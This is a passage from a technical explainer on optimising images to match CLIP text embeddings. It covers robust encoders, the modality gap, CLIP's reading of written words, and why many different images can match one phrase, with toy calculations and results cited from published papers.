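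FID ranges from 68.3 for the worst CLIP-JEM encoder to 23.4 for the best, and encoder size explains only part of the difference. The two encoders with 88 million parameters, a vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, differ by 33.5 points. A ConvNeXt processes images with small filters that slide across them. Ganz and Elad suspect that this design favours natural-looking images, and report that the transformer leaves a visible grid of patches. The architecture therefore acts as an image prior too. Croce and colleagues also used a ConvNeXt for their text inversions, which may explain some of the smoothness of their pictures.

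CLIP-JEM's FID of 23.4 is far better than the 72.5 that D'Orazio and colleagues reached without changing CLIP's weights, although they used fewer captions, which tends to worsen FID. But CLIP-JEM was trained to distinguish real photos from the images its own search produced. This is much like the training of a GAN, an image generator that learns by competing with a network that tries to tell its output from real photos. The extra realism may therefore come from the new training. That doesn't matter to someone who wants good pictures, but it makes CLIP-JEM a poor choice for finding out what the original CLIP associates with a phrase.

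### Does the picture still describe CLIP?

The main objection to using robust encoders is that retraining changes the model being studied. If an auditor wants to know what OpenAI's CLIP associates with "a nurse", an image optimised with an encoder that has different weights may show associations that CLIP doesn't have.

FARE offers the best reply, since its loss penalises any departure from the original embeddings. If it succeeded completely, the retrained encoder would classify ordinary photos just as the original does. The accuracy figures show how far it falls short. Schlarmann and colleagues tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and Croce and colleagues tested the ConvNeXt-B they used for text inversion, both on unaltered photos:

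| Encoder and retraining | ImageNet | Average of 13 other collections |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, original | 74.9% | 73.1% |
| ViT-L/14, FARE, limit 2/255 | 74.2% | 67.0% |
| ViT-L/14, FARE, limit 4/255 | 70.4% | 61.1% |
| ViT-L/14, TeCoA, limit 2/255 | 80.2% | 60.0% |
| ViT-L/14, TeCoA, limit 4/255 | 75.2% | 54.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B, original | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B, FARE, limit 4/255 | 62.6% | 60.2% |
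| ConvNeXt-B, TeCoA, limit 4/255 | 67.1% | 56.2% |

Outside ImageNet, FARE preserves much more than TeCoA, as intended, but the ConvNeXt still loses 11 points. TeCoA does better on ImageNet because it was trained on ImageNet's labels.

The losses also vary widely between datasets. With FARE at the larger limit, the ViT-L/14's accuracy falls only from 99.3 to 96.0 per cent on STL-10, which contains everyday animals and vehicles, but from 62.6 to 18.3 per cent on EuroSAT, which contains satellite photos. A picture of "a horse" from this encoder therefore probably reflects an association the original also has, but we could infer very little about the original from a failed picture of "farmland seen from space".

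Accuracy on photos doesn't show how an encoder will score optimised images, which aren't photos. A robust encoder has to give low scores to the noise that ordinary CLIP scores highly, or the search would return the same noise. Croce and colleagues tested this with image inversion, which optimises an image to match the embedding of a photo. The noise images produced with ordinary CLIP had an average similarity of 0.99 to their target photos when measured with that model, but only 0.34 when measured with the FARE encoder.

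The retraining also changes which photos the encoder treats as similar. Croce and colleagues used a test in which people had judged which of two pictures was more similar to a third. The original ConvNeXt matched their judgements 87.2 per cent of the time, the FARE version 90.6 per cent and the TeCoA version 92.3 per cent. This is an improvement for measuring visual similarity, as they present it, but a reason for caution when studying CLIP, because the readable pictures come from a model that has moved closer to human perception. They also cite findings that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture than ordinary ones do. A crisp outline in the picture may therefore make the original encoder seem to depend on outlines more than it does.

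Still, the retraining can't have supplied everything in the picture. FARE's retraining uses no text, and TeCoA's uses only the names of ImageNet's classes. If an encoder retrained by either method produces a recognisable portrait from a politician's name, the link between name and face almost certainly comes from CLIP's original training. This argument doesn't extend to CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM, which were trained on millions of captioned web images that could have included the same people.

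Some of CLIP's weaknesses also remain after retraining. On a test of prompts with several objects, CLIP-JEM did well at giving each object the right colour but badly at placing objects to the left or right of each other. Ganz and Elad attribute the poor placement to CLIP's known trouble with spatial relations, since their training started from CLIP's weights.

An ordinary CLIP model can also score the finished pictures. The CLIPSIM values for CLIP-JEM correspond to cosine similarities of 0.32 to 0.35, about what ordinary CLIP gives a photo that matches its caption well, so ordinary CLIP also associates these pictures with their captions. But it would score some noise much higher, and a good score for the whole picture doesn't show that every detail contributes to it.

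A robust encoder therefore gives good evidence that CLIP has learned to link a phrase with a visible subject, especially if FARE produced the encoder and the subject resembles the photos on which it still performs well. It gives weaker evidence about style, texture and the relative importance of details. It can't show the faint patterns that the original may also use, because the training is designed to suppress them. If a company uses the robust encoder in its product, the objection no longer applies, since the picture then describes the model in use. Schlarmann and colleagues designed FARE for this use, mainly to protect chatbots that accept images.

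*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applied FARE to the image encoders of two larger OpenCLIP models and extended its idea to text encoders, training them to keep a sentence's embedding stable when one character changes. When an attacker could change one character per text, a CLIP model sorted news texts by topic with 44.5 per cent accuracy before the new training and 63.3 per cent after it. A small misspelling in a phrase can therefore shift the target embedding before optimisation begins, and a robust image encoder does not prevent this.

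## The gap between text and image embeddings, and why letters appear

Even a correctly spelled phrase is a difficult target for image optimisation, because CLIP places texts and images in separate regions of the shared space. The optimisation therefore moves the image's embedding towards a point where no photo lies. CLIP also recognises written words, so an image may score well simply because it contains the phrase as lettering.

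### Two separate regions

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named the separation between the regions the modality gap. They encoded 5,000 MS-COCO photos and their captions, scaled every embedding to length 1, and measured the distance between the average photo and the average caption:

gap = ‖ (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ ‖

Here xᵢ is the embedding of photo i and yᵢ is the embedding of its caption. For OpenAI's CLIP the distance is 0.82, compared with 1.41 for two embeddings at right angles.

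A photo and a caption that fits it well usually have a cosine similarity of about 0.3, as the real artworks and their titles did. Two images, or two texts, score higher even when they have little in common. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.47 between pairs of CLIP's image embeddings and 0.51 between pairs of its text embeddings. A photo of soup may therefore be closer to a photo of a bus than to the words "a bowl of soup". *IsoCLIP* (Magistri, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found the same pattern.

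The gap also limits how well real pairs can match on average. For two embeddings of length 1,

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

The average squared distance between photos and their captions can't be smaller than the squared distance between the two averages, which is 0.82², or 0.67. The average cosine of real pairs therefore can't exceed 1 − 0.67/2, or 0.66. If it is about 0.3, the average squared distance is 1.4, and the gap between the averages accounts for roughly half of that. The other half varies from pair to pair, so moving every caption by the same amount can't remove it. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) also warns that the distance between the averages is only part of the separation, because the two groups also differ in how their embeddings spread out and cluster.

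The size of the gap depends on the model. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) reports that it shrinks fairly steadily as either encoder grows, except for a small rise when the largest image and text encoders are paired. A cosine of 0.35 may therefore be an excellent match in one model and a mediocre one in another.

### Why training leaves the gap open

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the state of the encoders before training. A neural network with random weights tends to squeeze all its outputs into a narrow cone, partly because many networks replace negative numbers with zero. This turns (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which point in opposite directions, into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. Over many layers the outputs draw closer together. In an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network, the average cosine between two outputs was 0.99. When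 Liang and colleagues initialised the same network 25 times with different random weights, each version's outputs fell in a different cone. The outputs of CLIP's two encoders therefore start out in different places.

Training then does little to bring the photo and caption embeddings together, because the loss depends only on how far the right caption's score is ahead of the others. If every score in a row of the table falls by c, each term in the loss is multiplied by the same factor, exp(−c/τ), which cancels out. Scores of 0.30 for the right caption and 0.15 for a wrong one therefore give the same loss as 0.95 and 0.80. Liang and colleagues also moved the two groups of embeddings towards each other in steps and recomputed the loss each time. They concluded that contrastive training keeps the groups a certain distance apart that depends on τ.

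Other researchers dispute the role of the starting weights. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes an idealised experiment without separate cones or other suspected causes, in which a gap remained after training. The paper attributes the gap to contrastive training itself and proposes the name "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes from the literature, including mismatched pairs, too little training and biased information in the training data. Whatever the cause, the target for text inversion lies outside the region of real photos.

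### A higher score can go with a worse picture

A toy embedding space with three dimensions shows how the gap affects the search. The first entry of an embedding stands for soup, the second stands for dogs, and the third is always 0.6 for photos and −0.6 for texts.

| Embedding | Entries | Cosine with the phrase "soup" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of soup | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.28 |
| Point between the regions | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
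| The phrase itself | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 1.00 |

No photo can score above 0.28 here, because the soup photo's embedding already matches soup as closely as the fixed third entry allows. The gradient at that point still points towards the phrase, so the search can raise the score further by lowering the third entry, which has nothing to do with soup. If the encoder gives such embeddings only to strange pixel patterns, the picture gets worse as the score rises.

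The boundary is less sharp in the real space, but the scores fit this account. The noise images for the ten artwork titles scored well above the real artworks. When D'Orazio and colleagues ran one phrase several times, the images from their own method had an average cosine of 0.32 with the phrase and those from Direct Ascent Synthesis had 0.30, about the same as a good photo.

Image inversion avoids the problem because its target is the embedding of an existing photo. Croce and colleagues found that it gave more realistic pictures than text inversion with the same robust encoders, and even recovered small details such as lettering from an embedding of only 640 numbers. They hypothesise that the modality gap is one reason. Another possible explanation is that a photo's embedding contains much more detail than a phrase's. The embedding of a particular photo of a bowl of soup may reflect the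 soup's colour, the table and the camera angle, whereas the phrase "a bowl of soup" specifies none of these. Their comparison changed both the target's region of embedding space and its amount of detail, so it can't show how much the gap matters.

### Searching over patch vectors instead of pixels

The effect of the gap is easier to see in a related method, optimisation-based visual inversion. A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a vector before processing the patches together. The method adjusts a few such vectors directly, instead of pixels, until the image encoder's output matches the phrase's embedding. It was originally meant to turn a text embedding into an image embedding for comparison with other texts, since CLIP is trained to compare images with texts, not texts with each other.

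The search can choose vectors that no patch of pixels would produce, so its result is an embedding rather than a picture. *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (Dell'Erba and Bagdanov, 2025) turns this embedding into a picture using Kandinsky 2.2, a generator that takes CLIP image embeddings as input. Such a generator normally relies on a prior, a network trained to convert a text embedding into a plausible image embedding. The paper compares its search with a prior called ECLIPSE and with feeding the text embedding straight into the generator.

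The more vectors the search could adjust, the closer it came to the phrase. After 1,000 steps, the cosine similarity was about 0.63 with one vector, 0.84 with three, 0.93 with six and 0.96 with nine. ECLIPSE stayed at about 0.65 but gave more realistic pictures than the search did with any of these numbers of vectors. With six or more vectors, the pictures looked much like those made from the text embedding. Dell'Erba and Bagdanov concluded that the search had left the region of image embeddings and was approaching the phrase.

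They then tried two penalties to hold it back. One uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding z lies from the average photo, relative to how much photos vary in that direction:

d(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here μ is the average and Σ the covariance of the embeddings of 40,000 MS-COCO photos. In one dimension, this is the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation. The other penalty pulls the result towards the MS-COCO photo that best matches the phrase.

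| Source of the image embedding | Cosine with the phrase | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding, used directly | 1.00 | 0.457 |
| Search, one vector | 0.63 | 0.253 |
| Search, six vectors | 0.93 | 0.450 |
| Six vectors, Mahalanobis penalty | 0.80 | 0.389 |
| Six vectors, pull towards nearest photo | 0.88 | 0.415 |
| ECLIPSE | 0.65 | 0.410 |

Both penalties lowered the cosine and, in the example pictures, improved realism. The pull towards the nearest photo worked best. When the Mahalanobis penalty was too strong, it produced a picture of a room whatever the phrase, probably because rooms are close to the average of MS-COCO. If the pull towards the nearest photo was too strong, the phrase no longer affected the search.

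The less realistic pictures score higher on the benchmark, T2I-CompBench++. Dell'Erba and Bagdanov point out that it often checks separate details, such as whether a book is red, and a picture can pass such checks without looking natural. In the row for one vector, the cosine is almost the same as ECLIPSE's, but the benchmark score is far lower. A moderate cosine is not enough, and the embedding also has to resemble those of real photos in other ways.

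As with other generators, these pictures are poor evidence about CLIP itself. Kandinsky was trained to generate images from image embeddings, so it may produce bad images from other embeddings for reasons unrelated to CLIP. But the score behaves the same way in pixel searches. Given enough freedom, a search that rewards only cosine similarity will leave the region of embedding space that photos occupy.

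### Rotating the target towards the images

D'Orazio and colleagues leave the score alone and move the target instead. Their correction, one of the steps in their method for storing an image as a small network, assumes that a phrase's embedding should move in the same way as the embeddings of similar captions would have to move to reach their photos. It has four steps:

1. Encode the phrase, giving the embedding t.
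2. Find the 256 captions in the LAION collection whose embeddings are closest to t, and the embeddings of their pictures.
3. Find the rotation R that brings the captions as close as possible to their pictures.
4. Use Rt as the target in place of t.

If the columns of E_T are the caption embeddings and the columns of E_I those of the pictures, step 3 solves

minimise ‖R E_T − E_I‖ subject to RᵀR = I

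The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The condition RᵀR = I restricts R to rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles, so the captions keep their relations to one another. Finding the best R under this condition is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. A singular value decomposition writes the table E_I E_Tᵀ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ only stretches. The best R is then UVᵀ.

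In two dimensions the calculation needs only angles. Suppose three captions and their pictures point in these directions:

| Pair | Caption | Picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato soup | 0° | 50° | 50° |
| Noodle soup | 20° | 80° | 60° |
| Pumpkin soup | 40° | 95° | 55° |

No single rotation fits all three pairs, but rotating every caption embedding by 55° leaves errors of only 5°, 5° and 0°. If the embedding of "a bowl of soup" is at 30°, this rotation moves the target to 85°, or from (0.87, 0.50) to (0.09, 1.00) in coordinates. An image that matches the new target perfectly has a cosine similarity of only cos 55°, or 0.57, with the original phrase.

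With real embeddings the fit is less well defined. The encoder that D'Orazio and colleagues used outputs 512-dimensional embeddings, and 256 captions can cover at most 256 of those dimensions. In the remaining dimensions many rotations fit equally well, and the software's choice among them is arbitrary. This may matter little for a phrase that resembles the captions, because most of its embedding lies in the dimensions they cover, but it could matter more for an unusual phrase with few close captions.

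The rotation can also bring in content from the retrieved pictures, like the bread in the earlier soup example.

D'Orazio and colleagues report that without the rotation the pictures had sharper outlines, more cluttered details and sometimes duplicated objects. In their test, though, removing it worsened the FID only slightly. This suggests that either the gap is not the main obstacle to realistic pictures or the rotation closes only a small part of it.

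A simpler correction adds the same vector to every text embedding, in the direction from the average caption embedding to the average photo embedding. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) found that such shifts sometimes helped and sometimes hurt performance on other tasks. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) examines how corrections change the classes that CLIP predicts for photos. Correcting the target may therefore make it easier to turn into a picture but slightly change the association it represents.

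Magistri and colleagues offer a more selective approach. Each encoder's last step multiplies its output by a table of weights, and the two tables together determine how CLIP compares images with texts. The researchers decomposed the product of these tables and found directions that mostly concern text, others that mostly concern images, and a broad middle group that both share. Keeping only the middle group improved comparisons of images with other images and of texts with other texts. They didn't test this on text inversion, but an experimenter could use the same directions to see how much of a high score comes from the shared group.

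### CLIP can read

CLIP has learned what written words mean, so a picture of the word "soup" can match the phrase "soup". Letters would therefore still appear even if the gap between text and image embeddings were closed completely.

Goh and colleagues demonstrated this with what they called typographic attacks. When they stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on a Granny Smith apple, CLIP classified the photo as an iPod, even though the apple was still in plain view. CLIP's top answer for a photo of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5 per cent. After they printed "pizza" on the photo in eight places, the top answer was "pizza", at 83.7 per cent.

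They also added text to 1,000 ImageNet photos and counted how often the intended class came out on top. These tests used a classifier trained on CLIP's image features, so they did not involve the text encoder:

| Text added | Intended class | Share of pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
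| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues searched for words that worked well, so a word picked at random would probably do worse. But "trash" and "meow" are not class names, so CLIP does more than match the spelling of a label. OpenAI traces the last attack to a "finance" neuron that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$".

In *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders* (2024), Vennam, Singh and colleagues tested whether the image encoder also captures the meaning of whole sentences. They turned sentences into images in twelve fonts and trained a simple classifier on the image embeddings to tell positive sentences from negative ones. A classifier trained on one common font also worked on others, typically scoring 0.7 to 0.78, where guessing gives about 0.5. As a control, they shuffled the characters or replaced each letter with the one nine places later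 in the alphabet. Scores fell to about 0.6 on the same font and close to 0.5 on others. The encoder therefore responds to the sentences' meaning as well as their appearance.

### Why the search writes

When an image only has to score well, letters are easier to produce than a picture of the object. A convincing bowl of soup needs a suitable shape, shading and surface, all in the right places, while the word "soup" needs four letters with enough contrast. In the experiments above, text that changed 7 or 8 per cent of the pixels often outweighed everything else in a photo.

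The usual remedies for noise don't prevent lettering. Letters can consist of broad strokes, which a smoothness penalty barely affects, and a word remains legible when the program shifts it, tilts it a little or changes its colour. If the image contains several copies of a word, at least one is likely to survive a crop. Robust encoders don't rule out lettering either, because they suppress only small pixel changes. The robust encoders of Croce and colleagues kept enough information about text for image inversion to reproduce it.

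Images optimised to match abstract phrases may be especially likely to contain letters. "The self concept" has no particular appearance, but a book cover with those words on it would fit. Vennam and colleagues found that CLIP captures the sentiment of sentences that describe no visible scene, so writing may be the most direct way for an image to match such a phrase.

### Subtracting a target

Fort and Whitaker use the negative prompt "Optical Character Recognition", the technical name for software that reads text in images, to discourage lettering. They explain that it keeps words describing the picture from appearing in it. They gave it a weight of −0.6 instead of −0.3 for images of a volcanic eruption in Iceland and a winter night in Cambridge.

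With v as the image's embedding, t as that of the phrase, q as that of "Optical Character Recognition", all scaled to length 1, and w as the size of the weight, the score becomes

v · t − w (v · q) = v · (t − wq)

The program thus searches for an image that matches a single new target, t − wq. Suppose t and q have a cosine of 0.5, about the average that Liang and colleagues found for two captions. The new target then compares with the two phrases as follows:

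| Weight | Cosine with the original phrase | Cosine with "Optical Character Recognition" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| −0.3 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| −0.6 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

A weight of −0.3 hardly changes the target's direction, but −0.6 turns it by about 37 degrees. The subtraction also removes whatever else CLIP associates with the subtracted phrase, perhaps scanned documents, receipts or screens. For "a newspaper" or "a stop sign", it discourages lettering that belongs in the picture.

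Subtracting a negative phrase may also reduce the modality gap. All text embeddings share a common part, which in the toy space was the third entry of −0.6. Subtracting 0.3 times the embedding of "dog" from that of "soup" and rescaling the result to length 1 changes that entry to −0.45, which is closer to the photos. So a negative phrase could make pictures more natural even if it had nothing to do with lettering. Fort and Whitaker don't measure how often letters appear with and without the subtraction. Subtracting an unrelated phrase with the same weight would help separate the two effects.

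### Is the lettering an artefact?

Unlike adversarial noise, lettering matches the phrase in a way people can understand. It also works on ordinary photos, such as the one of the apple labelled "iPod", so the effect is not limited to artificial images. An optimised image for "iPod" that contains the word correctly shows that CLIP associates the written word with the phrase. Anyone planning to filter images with CLIP needs to know this, because people could exploit it by writing on an object.

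The apple result is weak evidence that CLIP mistakes the apple for an iPod. The photo contains both an apple and the word "iPod", and none of the available labels describes an apple with a note on it, so CLIP had to score one of the two higher. The result shows how strongly the writing affects the classification, but the embedding may still represent the apple.

However, the written word is of little use to someone who wants to know what visual features CLIP associates with an iPod. It mostly repeats the prompt, and it can take the place of shapes and colours that the optimisation would otherwise have to produce. Removing it is reasonable for that purpose, as long as the experimenter reports the negative phrase along with the picture.

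Words that appear in the image are more informative when they are not in the phrase. If optimising for "waste container" produced the word "trash", this would reveal a link that the experimenter had not supplied. Subtracting "Optical Character Recognition" at the outset would hide that link.

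## Why one phrase has many matching images

Even if all the remedies work, and the optimised image for "a bowl of soup" shows soup with no grain or lettering, the result isn't unique. Another run from different noise may return a different bowl, seen from another angle, with much the same score. Both images belong to a very large set that CLIP associates with the phrase, and the starting noise and the image prior help determine which one the search returns.

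### Counting the matches

Starting noise tends to survive the plain loop because an image can change slightly in at least 150,016 of 150,528 independent directions without changing its 512-entry embedding. Keeping only the score constant imposes one condition instead of 512, so at least 150,527 directions remain.

These figures describe slopes, so they hold only for small changes. Counting all possible images and embeddings is cruder but avoids this limit. With 8 bits per value, there are 2^1,204,224 possible images, but 512 entries of 16 bits can form at most 2^8,192 embeddings. On average, at least 2^1,196,032 images share each embedding. Nearly all of these images look like noise, so neither calculation shows how many recognisable pictures fit a phrase.

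The four-pixel encoder makes the problem visible. It gives the image (1, 2, 2, 2) the embedding (3, 4), and it gives the same embedding to (0, 3, 4, 0), which has a bright stripe in the middle. In fact every image of the form (a, 3 − a, b, 4 − b) has this embedding. The score can't favour one over another, but a penalty can:

| Pixels, all with embedding (3, 4) | Total variation | Sum of squared values |
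|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 4, 0) | 5.10 | 25.00 |
| (1, 2, 2, 2) | 1.00 | 13.00 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 2, 2) | 0.50 | 12.50 |
| (1.42, 1.58, 1.92, 2.08) | 0.41 | 12.53 |

Of all the images with this embedding, the third row has the smallest sum of squares, so a penalty on squared values produces its sharp edge in the middle. The last row has the smallest total variation, so a smoothness penalty produces its gradual fade. The fade comes from the penalty and is not evidence that the encoder responds to gradual fades.

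### Details that do not reach the embedding

The simplest reason matching images can differ is that the encoder discards some of what is in a picture. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied how much image networks discard. They changed white noise until a network's internal responses matched its responses to a natural image. They call the results model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart.

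People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did little better than guessing on metamers for the last stages of ten standard vision networks, although each network recognised its own metamers as well as the originals. Other networks generally failed to recognise them too, which suggests that much of what each network discards is specific to that network.

Feather and colleagues deliberately used no image prior. They argue that priors make visualisations look more natural and so hide how meaningless a network's matches can be to people. When they added a smoothness penalty for one network, people recognised more of its metamers, but still fewer than those of an adversarially trained version. A clean optimised image is therefore an unusual member of the set of matches, selected by a rule the experimenter chose.

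CLIP also gives similar embeddings to some images that people can easily tell apart. *un2CLIP* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a test with 135 pairs of images that CLIP places close together but DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, places far apart. The images in a pair may differ in the direction something faces, the number of objects or the viewpoint. Their CLIP embeddings are not identical, but a search that stops near its target could return either image.

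Li, Zhao and colleagues express the information loss as the conditional entropy H(x | E(x)), the uncertainty remaining about an image x given its embedding E(x). If exactly four equally likely images shared an embedding, the remaining uncertainty would be two bits.

### Several meanings and several scenes

Pictures with quite different embeddings can also match one phrase equally well. The word "crane" names a wading bird and a machine for lifting loads, but the text encoder gives it a single embedding. In a toy space without a modality gap, let the first entry stand for birds and the second for building machinery, and let "crane" have the embedding (0.6, 0.8):

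| Picture | Embedding | Cosine with "crane" |
|---|---|---|
| The bird by a lake | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| The machine on a building site | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| The bird perched on the machine | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 |

An image that combines both meanings of "crane", the bird and the machine, scores highest, although hardly anyone who writes the word means both. A search that can reach such an image will tend towards it, perhaps producing a steel tower with feathers. If the starting point or the prior makes it hard to reach, the search will probably return only one meaning.

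Goh and colleagues report that, for neurons that respond to several kinds of image, ordinary feature visualisation often produced a nonsensical mix of all the kinds or showed just one. Similarly, an image optimised for "crane" may show only the machine even if CLIP has learned about the bird, or a feathered tower even if CLIP can tell the two apart.

"A construction crane" removes the ambiguity, but a harbour, a skyline or a close-up of a hook can all still match it. If two image embeddings each have a cosine of s with the phrase's embedding, their cosine with each other can be as low as 2s² − 1. For s = 0.3, which is typical of a good photo, that is −0.82, so they could point in nearly opposite directions. Real image embeddings are much closer together than this, but you can still tell little about the scene from a cosine of 0.3.

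### Searches that stop at different peaks

Gradient ascent stops improving an image when no small change raises its score, even if a very different image would score higher. Suppose a bird facing left and its mirror image score equally well. An image halfway between them would show two half-transparent birds and probably score lower, so a search that has begun to form a bird facing left will usually keep that direction. A mistake, such as a beak in the wrong place, can also persist if correcting it would first lower the score.

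Encoding the finished images again helps explain why two runs differ. If the embeddings are nearly the same, the images differ in details that the encoder discards. If the embeddings differ but their similarity scores with the phrase are about equal, the images show different content that fits the phrase equally well. A clearly lower score in one run suggests that the optimisation got stuck or needed more steps.

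### How much the pictures vary between runs

Croce and colleagues ran image inversion several times with a robust encoder, changing only the random start. The reconstructions of each photo differed mainly by small shifts and mirror flips, while the subject stayed the same. They conclude that the encoder captures what an image shows and ignores other aspects, as people do.

That is encouraging, but a photo's embedding specifies much more than a phrase's, so images optimised to match a phrase should vary more. The robust training may also have reduced the variation, since Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training removed some of the peculiarities of individual networks.

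Fort and Whitaker published four text-inversion runs of Direct Ascent Synthesis, their method of building an image from layers, for each of two scenes. The images of a volcanic eruption in Iceland all had similar plumes and fitted them into the landscape similarly. The images of Cambridge on a winter night shared architectural motifs and a wintry atmosphere. Lighting, perspective and small details varied. They take this as a sign that the search reliably finds meaningful regions of CLIP's embedding space, but say that quality can vary from run to run.

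Some of this agreement was bound to occur, because the prompts asked for an eruption and for a winter night. Anything the prompt didn't mention but every run contained would be more informative. Four runs are also too few to show the full range. If a certain kind of scene appears in a share q of all runs, the chance that n runs all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a scene appears in one run out of five, there is a 41 per cent chance that four runs will all miss it. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once requires 14 runs, or 59 if the scene appears in one run out of twenty.

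Even many runs wouldn't measure how strongly CLIP associates each scene with the phrase. If 45 out of 50 pictures for "crane" show the machine, the optimiser may simply reach the machine more easily from noise. Feather and colleagues similarly warn that their own method may not sample evenly from all of a network's metamers.

### When runs agree because of the prior

Comparing runs doesn't reliably separate CLIP's contribution from chance, because a feature that appears in every run may come from the smoothness penalty. In the four-pixel example, the gradual fade has a lower penalty than any other image with the embedding (3, 4). A hundred searches that keep this embedding and minimise the penalty would all end at the fade, whatever their starting noise, even though the encoder doesn't measure whether an image fades gradually.

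Larger searches have the same weakness. Fort and Whitaker made all eight of their pictures with the same layers, random shifts, three encoders and negative phrase to discourage lettering. If every eruption has soft, broad shading, the layers could be the cause.

A better comparison varies the prior as well as the starting point. If harbours still appear for "a construction crane" whether the experimenter optimises pixels, layers or the weights of a small network, they more likely come from the phrase and the encoder than from the prior. This comparison can't rule out a bias that all the priors share, such as the one towards broad shapes.

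Removing the prior altogether isn't a solution either. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues place constraints on a scale from unconstrained optimisation to real photos from a dataset. Stronger constraints make the pictures more realistic and closer to the network's normal use, but they also bring back the misleading correlations that weak constraints avoid.

### Starting from many places

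The simplest way to show the range is to publish many runs and measure how much they differ. *Determinism of Randomness* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses the average distance between all pairs of n pictures:

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σ d(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

*Determinism of Randomness* computes d in two ways, one based on the cosine similarity of embeddings from a model such as CLIP and the other using LPIPS, which measures difference in appearance. If three pictures for "crane" have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and d is 1 minus the cosine, the distances are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and their mean, D, is 0.37.

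Comparing images from different text-inversion runs requires both a CLIP-based distance and LPIPS. The CLIP-based distance can't detect differences in details that CLIP discards, because those details don't affect its embeddings. A low CLIP distance with a high LPIPS distance would suggest that the runs produced the same content in different forms.

Starting from different noise doesn't guarantee different pictures. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that image generators can return nearly the same picture repeatedly, and that choosing the starting points more carefully restores variety. Another option is to start from varied photos. In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training* (2025), which optimises a compressed form of the image, picking the starting picture at random from the 1 per cent most similar to the prompt gave a better FID than always taking the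 closest. But a starting photo can leave traces in the result, as the neon city did in the experiments by D'Orazio and colleagues, so this variety may come from the photos rather than from CLIP.

### Rewarding differences

Olah and colleagues optimised several images together and added a diversity term, which rewards the images for being unlike each other. It compares them through the responses of filters in one of the network's layers. For each image, the program multiplies the responses of filters i and j at every position and adds up the products:

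Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(position) · aⱼ(position)

The table G records which features occur together but not where, because the sum runs over all positions. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of different images. Moving a bird to another corner hardly changes G and so earns almost nothing, while replacing feathers with steel changes it a great deal. Adapted to text inversion, the objective for a group of images would be

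maximise Σₐ cos(V(xₐ), T(p)) − λ Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

where λ sets how much the differences count.

One of their examples shows that a single picture can mislead. The ordinary visualisation of one neuron contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mostly to fur. The photos that activated it were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon similar in colour and texture to dog fur. Another neuron turned out to respond to cats, foxes and cars.

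The term can also create differences unrelated to the target. Olah and colleagues report unrelated eyes in some pictures and note that the method doesn't separate footballs from golf balls as cleanly as a collection of photos would. With a large λ, making an image differ from the others can raise the objective more than making it match the phrase, so each picture's match score matters as much as its novelty.

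*TPSO* (2025), another method for image generators, varies the phrase's embedding instead. It pushes several variants apart while keeping each one's cosine similarity to the original near a chosen value. In text inversion, these variants could serve as separate targets, and this limit would keep them from drifting far from the phrase.

### Asking for one facet at a time

A diversity term leaves the kind of difference open, whereas the faceted feature visualisation of Goh and colleagues lets the experimenter choose it. It grew out of Olah's work on diversity and has three steps:

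1. Collect images on a theme, such as faces, buildings or written text.
2. Train a simple linear classifier on the responses of the network's lower layers to tell these images from ordinary ones. This gives a list of weights w.
3. Optimise the image to activate the neuron, with an added reward for responses typical of the theme.

If g(x) is the list of lower-layer responses to image x and f computes the neuron's activation from them, the objective is

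maximise f(g(x)) + wᵀ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

The operation ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) measures how much each response affects the neuron. A response that is typical of faces but doesn't affect the neuron has a gradient of zero, so it isn't rewarded. Goh and colleagues found that multiplying by the gradient made the pictures far better.

For text inversion, f could be the cosine similarity with the phrase. Themes of animals and building sites might then give one clear picture for each meaning of "crane". But the experimenter chose the theme, so an animal in the animal picture is weak evidence that CLIP links the word to animals. Applying the same theme to an unrelated phrase would show how much the added reward can produce by itself.

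### Decoders that draw many images for one embedding

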